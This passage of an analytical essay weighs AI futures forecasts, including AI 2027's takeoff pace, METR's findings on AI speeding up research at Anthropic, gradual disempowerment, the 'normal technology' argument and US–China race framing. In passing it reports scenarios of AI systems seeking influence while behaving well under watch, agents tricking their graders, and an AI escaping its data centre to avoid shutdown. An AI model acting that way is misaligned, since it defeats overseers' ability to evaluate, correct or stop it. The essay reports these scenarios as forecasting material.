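The slower pace would lengthen the takeoff as well as delay it. *AI 2027* has AI advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence within the twelve months of 2027. At 65% of that scenario's pace, this would take about eighteen months, from late 2027 to mid-2029, too long to count as fast under a one-year rule. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that it would take two years, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

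Part of the shortfall may come from how the scenario was written. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as its author's own view, points out that choosing the most likely next event at each step produces an unrealistically smooth story. Suppose that ten possible disruptions, such as a war or a strict new law, each have an independent 10% chance of happening. The most likely single path contains none of them, yet the chance of avoiding all ten is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Surprises can also speed things up, but the essay's author thinks they can slow things down more.

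A score of 65% also doesn't show that a slower scenario would have done worse. On the February figure, a rival that predicted exactly half of *AI 2027*'s pace would have been too slow by a factor of 1.3, while *AI 2027* was too fast by a factor of about 1.5. On the July figure, the rival would have been too slow by about 1.5 and *AI 2027* too fast by about 1.3. Either scenario would have done far better than one in which progress stalled in 2025. The grading is therefore strong evidence against a stall in that period, but weak evidence on whether fast or fairly fast was the better forecast.

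### The forecasts of 2026

During 2026 the same forecasters moved their dates earlier. Their main milestone was the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these medians:

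| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The medians carry a lot of uncertainty. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. An earlier date also doesn't mean a faster takeoff. In the August update, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the real world was moving at 70–90% of *AI 2027*'s pace. They also changed their model to account for the training runs a company needs before it can use better algorithms, which lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff.

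Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast dates again on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

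The biggest reason was a report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speed-up that came about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Real progress had been slower than the scenario on most measures, but it was now ahead on the one that matters most for an intelligence explosion. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

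### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to produce *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

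Ajeya Cotra, a METR colleague who didn't work on the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling the pace of AI progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Overall AI ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If each had supplied half of past progress and only algorithmic progress sped up, it would have to triple for the total to double, from 0.5 + 0.5 to 1.5 + 0.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

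Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so doubling that progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, and Cotra ultimately guesses that AI must be multiplying research labour by about ten. She compares this to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside. If that produces better AI, which speeds up research again, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

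Anthropic's staff report a similar speed-up, of about twelve times, but that is weak support. In May, METR (2026) had found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Faster coding is also easy to mistake for faster research. In a LessWrong post, Thomas Kwa considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work used to take half of a team's time, even instant coding could at most double the team's output.

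*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's wider tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Choosing which question to study is a similar skill, and an intelligence explosion would eventually need AI to be good at it.

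Two statements from Google DeepMind look contradictory. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

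Both statements can be true, because AI could be doing a large share of the work behind each advance while the advances get harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. AI can also be heavily involved without working alone. At Google, the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. A lab chief explaining quick releases also has some reason to stress AI's contribution, while a company assessing its own risks has some reason to play it down.

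On this evidence, bias alone poorly explains why fast scenarios are popular. Progress has sped up at one leading company, and AI is probably the main cause. Forecasters who had said their own scenario was too fast have moved their estimates back towards its dates. Still, Cotra and the *AI 2027* forecasters drew on the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. A doubled rate of progress is also far short of a fast takeoff, which would require the acceleration to keep compounding, including in the kinds of research where models are still weak.

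There is less support for a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. But he thinks the company's internal models show that progress has sped up more generally. If he is right, the most important change of 2026 was faster progress without much discontinuity.

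### Whether one moment will decide

Faster research does make a deciding moment more plausible. If research runs ten times as fast as usual, a company that keeps a three-month lead is ahead by thirty months of ordinary progress. People also have less time to notice and reverse a bad decision.

But the lead may not stay the same, because rivals speed up too. The MIRI essay calls it very wrong to treat one company as a front-runner with everyone else three or more months behind. Researchers change jobs and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal them. *AI 2027* expects the gaps to widen as the best models help their owners build the next ones. The METR figures, 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers, don't settle whether one company is pulling away. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested two explanations for the difference, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have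 been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

The same MIRI essay describes a fast disaster that doesn't depend on a single turning point. Its author expects people to lose control of the world to AI, most likely in 2028, only slightly later than in *AI 2027*, but in this version the disaster would happen whichever way the committee voted. By the time of the vote, Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, seen that the committee might shut it down, and escaped from its data centre as a precaution. If the American and Chinese governments both paused, enthusiasts would take models to other countries and start again. A disaster might also build up slowly, with no deciding moment.

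*AI 2027* splits into its two endings at a close vote, but this is poor evidence that a real outcome would depend on one. The slowdown ending was added later, so the story needed a point where the paths divide, and a close vote makes a good climax.

Real thresholds can be much harder to see. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. If they had, nobody announced it at the time. A company's or government's response to such a crossing could still be decisive.

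To learn whether one decision matters that much, researchers would have to run the same situation many times and change the decision. The closest available substitute is the set of about 25 tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027*. The MIRI essay's author has encouraged Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how these exercises ended. If most of those that ended well shared one choice, that would support the single-vote plot, at least among players who accepted the organisers' assumptions. If they reached good endings by many routes, the case for a single turning point would be much weaker, however fast AI progressed in the exercises.

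## Gradual, mixed and uneventful futures

Many possible futures contain no deciding vote and no overnight jump in ability. People who complain that such futures are missing may mean ones where change is gradual, or ones where people muddle through, whatever the pace. They may also mean futures where AI becomes ordinary and people stop treating it as a subject of its own, much as few people now hold opinions about electric motors.

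A future can be gradual, mixed or uneventful without being all three. Parliaments could muddle through a very fast change by patching laws every few weeks, and a slow change could end in disaster. AI could also become ordinary while putting many people out of work. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, describes people adopting generative AI in a way so normal that it is boring. Even if that is right, it is weak evidence of where the technology leads.

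*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value*, an undated essay of a few hundred words, argues against the belief that the future will be worth either almost nothing or almost everything it could be. The author expects something close to muddling through, with a compromise between many parties, much like the present. In the author's view, weaker AIs will already have changed the world, and probably toughened it, before any AI can overpower it. AI may be superhuman at mathematics without being superhuman at everything, and people may find it easier to trade with AIs than many suppose. The author calls this list quick and dirty.

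### Slow futures that end badly

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known early case that AI could bring a slow catastrophe. In the first of the two parts of his 2019 post *What failure looks like*, machine learning makes people steadily better at reaching goals they can measure, but they improve more slowly at achieving what those measures are meant to track. For example, a police force can cut reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and a system that strongly optimizes for fewer reports may do both. Over the years, as systems that optimize for such measures spread, people lose the ability to steer the world.

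In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence, since such systems have good reason to perform well while people are watching. Then a war, natural disaster or other shock sets off a chain of failures across many automated systems, and people never regain control. The build-up takes years, but the collapse could happen quickly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI sought influence, every AI did what its owner asked, and there was no jump in ability. The paper starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and shop, but mostly because these systems can't run without people.

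| System | Why it serves people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | About 60% of US output goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of it, so firms mostly make what people want | Wages shrink, and production shifts towards what AI-run businesses need |
| Culture | Ideas need human followers, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out with them | AI systems create and spread ideas, including ones that harm people |
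| States | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders | Taxes come from AI profits, and machines do much of the policing and fighting |

Competition then drives the replacement of people by AI. A firm that keeps strict human oversight is slower than a rival that gives it up, and states face similar pressure from other states. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, and employers stop paying for the training. That makes human workers less competitive, which speeds up the replacement.

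Decline in one of the three systems also worsens the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money on lobbying and changing public attitudes. Remedies can backfire too. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a state that no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments have less need to listen to their citizens.

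Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a smaller share of the economy but can still get richer. If, to use invented figures, people control 90% of an economy of 100 units and later 10% of an economy of 1,000, their holdings rise from 90 units to 100, and the growth figures would show a boom. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't get what they need to live.

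Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in Kulveit and colleagues' story slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says every feedback loop in it makes the danger worse, although societies have often resisted or redirected new technologies. He also expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to provoke conflict, which could turn a slow future into an abrupt one. The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and part of their answer is that remedies can backfire. They show that resistance could fail, but not that it usually would. A story of decline that leaves out strikes, bans and reversals may be as unrealistically smooth as a takeoff story that leaves out wars and delays.

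### The argument from slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest account of a slow future in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades. They present this as the median outcome.

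They divide the path from laboratory to society into stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations adopt the products and reorganise around them.

Products improve through real-world use, which can be slow. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, but it took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people. Organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so a product may have to learn how each one works.

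Adoption is slowest where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behavior, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a hospital tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in use. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the illness.

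Less risky work changes slowly as well. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for at most 3.5% of their working hours. Those figures are now over two years old, so the comparison with electricity is stronger evidence. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how people worked in them.

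Because the stages follow one another, speeding up one can save at most the time that stage takes. If invention took 5 years, product development 10 and adoption 20, instant invention would cut the total only from 35 years to 30. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve. To refute it, a critic has to show that AI would shorten the later stages too.

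*Lab vs. Life*, a close examination of the argument, describes one way this could happen. An AI that becomes a superhuman programmer might pick up general skills that let it advance in other fields with little real-world feedback. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and sees no reason why it wouldn't. Companies can pay people to record themselves at work and train AI on the recordings. An AI with the full range of human skills could also redesign the factory and manage the changeover, so the 10 years and the 20 would both shrink, though not to zero, since a drug trial still has to wait for patients to recover or relapse.

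*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is a strange word for the systems Narayanan and Kapoor picture, which would think almost as flexibly as people. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. If so, wishful thinking helps gradual futures spread, just as drama helps sudden ones, but neither effect shows that the arguments for those futures are wrong.

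Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Kulveit and colleagues, although both describe slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in charge, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes, and they predict that people will spend a growing share of their work supervising AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on supervision to lose out to competitors. The history of self-driving cars supports the first view, since the cautious Waymo leads while the more aggressive Cruise and Uber left the business. But crashes are easy to see, and regulators can revoke a company's licence, as they did with Cruise. Careless AI in advertising or investment might cost its owner much less.

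### How the argument has changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted much of the news about faster progress. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, though parts of the framework might eventually need revising. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan told a machine learning conference that the framework was right "unless and until" some discontinuity made AI's future effects unlike its past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, the development that would most threaten the framework. This wording is more cautious than before, but he still argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

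In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Kapoor and his colleagues complain that few people take both the technology and the obstacles to using it seriously. They have an interest in saying so, since they were launching an organisation to fill that gap, but their complaint matches the shortage of detailed mixed futures.

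Three days later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explained why he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put it most of a decade away. He changed his mind because he thinks automated AI research will compress years of progress into one. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped him research and write the essay, so it isn't an independent check on that group's forecasts. If Patel is right, a slow future would have to come from delays in the stages after invention, where Narayanan and Kapoor had put most of the delay from the start.

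### The everyday stories that scholars miss

A different complaint is that stories leave out the small, practical uses of AI. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews from the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics. The interviewers asked which stories about AI were dominant and which were missing. The scholars described a split between AI as a threat and AI as the answer to every problem.

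Chubb and colleagues' interviewees said the subjects missing from stories about AI included cooking, gardening, cleaning, dating, bird migration, care for the elderly, and timers that remind people to stretch. More than half wanted to hear more about AI in art and creative work. One pointed out that AI does much of its useful work in factories, farms and postal sorting, which stories seldom cover. Another expected many stories about AI to be "boring stories". Chubb and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to the fact that less sensational stories attract fewer readers and less advertising money. They also blame the motives of the companies and media that tell the dominant stories.

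Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what professionals believed about AI stories, not the stories themselves. They also assumed in their questions that some stories dominated and others were missing, and they didn't measure how much attention either kind received. The attention explanation is plausible, but these interviews don't test it. The review of computing papers did find everyday scenarios.

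Some of the answers are also out of date. Several scholars considered human-level AI a matter for science fiction, and one dismissed the idea that AI could substitute for people as nonsense. After the progress of the past six years, that skepticism is no longer a good reason to prefer everyday stories. An everyday story set in 2035 has to include AI far more capable than a robot vacuum cleaner. Also, most of the missing stories were hopeful, whereas a muddling-through future would include mixed results, such as an AI tutor that helps some children and bores others.

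### Why slow futures are hard to tell

A slow future is hard to write about, even for a writer who doesn't care about attracting readers, partly because it has no natural ending like a takeover or a treaty. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a world with much more advanced AI but not what comes after it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare looking further ahead to trying to foresee computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. That caution is sensible in a forecast, but it leaves a storyteller with a setting and no plot. The paper's most specific predictions are that certain things won't happen, such as AI clearly beating trained people at forecasting elections.

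Slow change also seems to need no explanation. Anyone who predicts extinction will be asked how it would happen, and a scenario is a good way to answer, but someone who predicts decades of adjustment may seem to have predicted nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many readers found their thesis almost tautological. Yet a forty-year delay in benefiting from electric motors is quite surprising. A good account of it would have to say who put off rebuilding, what the delay cost them, and which workers lost their jobs when the rebuilding finally happened.

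The details of a gradual future are also hard to get right. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's abilities are easier to predict than its effects on society. They cite Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, which was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the direction of its social effects, as he has conceded. By 2025, AI companions and chatbots that feed users' delusions had surprised most observers, while the predicted wave of election manipulation hadn't happened. Even if AI stopped improving, they say, its social effects in three to five years would be unpredictable. This is a bigger problem for stories about slow futures, which are mostly about social effects, than for stories about a fast takeoff, which can spend much of their length following the technology inside one company.

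### The slow futures that already exist

Sets of contrasting scenarios usually include a slow case, and CFG describes its own in some detail. In Plateau, which runs from 2025 to 2029, AI companies run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. Investors lose interest, and small, cheap models spread. One company then stakes everything on a last giant training run. If the run fails, a mild AI winter follows and AI becomes just another tool. If it succeeds, criminals soon have powerful AI, and ransomware overwhelms shops and town governments.

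Even Plateau needed a turning point, and only one of its two endings is quiet. Each of CFG's five scenarios has two endings, so a lasting plateau is one ending in ten. Plateau also wrongly has AI progress flattening by late 2026, when it was in fact speeding up. A slow scenario can still be useful, but it needs a new reason for the slowness, such as the obstacles to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

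CFG also argues that non-disruptive futures are unlikely, because even wide use of existing AI could change work and cultural institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor broadly agree, since they compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. Because both sides consider an uneventful future unlikely despite disagreeing about the pace of change, the scarcity of such futures in published work is weak evidence of skew when judged against how likely they are. This reasoning doesn't extend to gradual and mixed futures, because both can be very disruptive.

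Gradual accounts have also found readers. Jedlička counts gradual risk scenarios as a new class and discusses four recent examples. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay quickly became the most influential thing either had done, and *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, introduced it as extremely influential. But these accounts are mostly arguments about how change works. Slow, mixed futures told year by year, with the detail and readership of *AI 2027*, are much harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor's book, planned for 2027, will expand their framework, and they have already explained why they don't want to describe a world further ahead.

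## US–China rivalry and the regions left out

The most detailed AI futures tend to share a setting, whether they are fast or slow. All four stories in the coded table that reach superintelligence have the United States and China in the lead. This pattern combines a two-country frame, in which only the United States and China can affect the outcome, with an American viewpoint, in which American institutions make the choices and others react. A story can have one without the other. A thriller about Chinese officials trying to beat Washington to superintelligence would keep the two-country frame but drop the American viewpoint. A story told from the American viewpoint could also include more countries, for example by having a president bargain with India, Brazil and the European Union.

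### Who acts in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues give China a large role in *AI 2027*. In mid-2026 its leader, who has long distrusted software companies, begins to nationalise AI research and sends most of the country's new AI chips to one giant site at a nuclear power plant. DeepCent is then about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese spies think they can steal an OpenBrain model, but perhaps only once, so China's leaders wait for a better one and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has cut its site off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan.

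By September DeepCent is only two months behind, which becomes a main argument against shelving Agent-4. China's actions therefore matter a great deal, but Americans make the decision. China also wants an arms control treaty because it fears losing, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

In "AI 2027", countries other than the US and China mostly watch. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it counts only outside release as deployment, so it tells Britain nothing about models it uses only internally. When a newspaper reveals Agent-4, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but the American committee votes without any of these countries.

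By the scenario's figures, American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 and China has 10%. The remaining 20% is as much as OpenBrain has and twice what China has, yet nobody in the story does anything with it. It is presumably split among many owners, but China's computing power was scattered too until its government gathered it, and a group of other governments could try the same.

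### Observers in *Plan A*

*Plan A* describes the US and China replacing their rivalry with a treaty. China has a reason to sign because it is losing and would be better off with an enforced tie.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes the remaining countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. He calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. He says any chip companies and factories outside the United States and China are in "client states".

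Alexander wrote parts of *Plan A* but is not one of its named authors. They give other countries a larger role. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, the agreement would start with two countries and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check on the other countries. Because companies would have to publish their research, firms in more countries could catch up. In a passage of the scenario quoted in the critical post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, countries ban a training practice when "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider it unsafe.

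Majority voting weighted by clout could give the smaller countries real power or none. Suppose the United States has 45% of the clout, China 35% and the smaller countries 20%. If the smaller countries vote together, they decide every dispute between the two big powers, because neither has a majority without them. If the United States has 55%, it has a majority alone, and no other country's vote can change the result.

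The scenario's example of a dispute suggests that the smaller countries would have little say. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators are happy, but American ones are alarmed. The US president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. The critical post objects that a treaty should specify how to settle such disputes. If only two countries have a vote, nobody can break a tie, and neither would gladly let others do so. China might particularly fear that a group of democracies would outvote it. One of *Plan A*'s authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better deal.

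China may not want the deal. The same post puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. A confident rising power might not believe it needs such an invasive treaty to survive. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. He reports that individual authors give *Plan A* a 3–15% chance. The interview gives 5–20%, but for the broader event of *Plan A* "or something like it".

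### Labs, chips and bargaining power

A serious argument for the two-country frame is that American and Chinese companies have the best models, and the two countries control the chips and computing power that anyone else would need to catch up. On this argument, other countries can't build a rival system or stop the leaders from building theirs, so a forecaster can leave them out without much loss.

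The claim about companies is the strongest. Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The leading closed models are American. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both figures are fairly close to the six months in *AI 2027*. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the full gap is probably wider.

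But people outside China can download open-weight models too. A ministry in Jakarta or a hospital group in São Paulo can run a system only months behind the best public ones without permission from the US or Chinese government. It still needs chips to run the model, and many more to train the next one. If AI research is accelerating as much as METR's evidence suggests, a lag of a few months may also come to matter a lot. Open models therefore do much more to weaken the claim that only two countries can use advanced AI than the claim that only two can lead.

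The claim about chips is weaker. In *AI 2027* itself, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the fast memory that AI chips need. These countries can't easily build a leading model alone, but they could delay other countries' models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, technology and industrial data to keep meaningful independence. It says their best opportunity is in robots and factories.

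A bolder proposal is for such countries to build leading models together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) calculates that their pooled computing power would probably be enough within a few years, although keeping up would take much more money. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent readily available to such a project, because it includes people like a French or Indian researcher who has spent twenty years in California.

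These countries may not use their power independently. Alexander's phrase "client states" is rude, but recent diplomacy gives it some support. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a declaration in June under an American initiative to secure the supply of AI technology. The group's members include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil and ten African countries among the founders of a body that China proposed. Countries are gathering around the two powers, roughly as the frame would predict. But the fact that both powers are recruiting other countries also suggests that those countries make a difference.

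The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security tests whether countries other than the United States and China can act on their own. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The agreement is poor evidence that middle powers can restrain anyone. Still, three large American companies made a promise to France that their own government had not made, which a story that treats each country as a single actor would leave out.

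The frame also relies on the idea that the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an essay doubting this, because Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow soon after American ones, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. Unless the first country's advantage is immediately decisive, suppliers, customers and allies will have years to bargain. The two-country frame is therefore a reasonable guess about who builds superintelligence if it comes soon, but a worse one about who could slow it down or who will have influence afterwards.

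### Whether race stories cause races

Some researchers think that describing AI as a race is itself dangerous. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of the rhetoric from those of an actual race. Talk of a race can make conflict more likely and encourage people to cut corners on safety, even if no actual race has begun.

A simple model shows how a story could do this. Suppose two governments would both prefer a careful pace, but each fears being the only careful one. The table gives invented scores for how well one government does in each case.

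| This government | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that officials assign to the rival racing. Being careful is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Racing is better when *p* is above one third. If newspaper stories and speeches raise the officials' estimate from 20% to 40%, the officials will switch to racing even though nobody's aims have changed. The rival sees this, raises its own estimate, and switches too.

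The model's result changes if a government gains most by racing while its rival is careful. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better at every value of *p*, so the stories have no effect. People who disagree about race rhetoric often disagree about which of these two situations is real. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's long-term effects, makes the related point that the number of people building AI quickly doesn't prove that speed is in their interest. If a fast-built superintelligence would escape its makers' control, racing alone may be worth much less than 3.

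Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), where he argues that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies.

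Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, compares the story with China's published plans. China's main AI strategy, AI+, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan says only that China will explore paths to general AI. The government also had not made a concerted effort to pool computing power, which *AI 2027* expected it to do in mid-2026. In October, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

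Public plans can mislead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Beijing's internal debates are hidden, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive rule changes. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have also said they want AGI, though Chinese companies spend a fraction of what American ones do.

Evidence that the race story has affected the United States is much stronger. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official came to see this as a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings from 2023 and 2024, found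 that company representatives linked light regulation to American values and that senators then took up the link. *Yellow Techno-Peril* argues that the rhetoric also draws on anti-Chinese racial ideas, which could make China seem more threatening than its actions justify.

None of this shows that the story has made China race. If Rendall and colleagues are right, nearly a decade of American warnings has not yet done so. There is some support for a weaker claim, that the story makes it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. When the American plan came out in 2025, with a first line about a race for global dominance, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said it made life very hard for them.

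The main reply to these critics is that the rivalry exists whether or not anyone writes about it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race will intensify because the two countries already compete over so much else. A 2026 Hoover Institution paper by the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, agrees that the competition is real but argues that the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins permanently needs closer examination.

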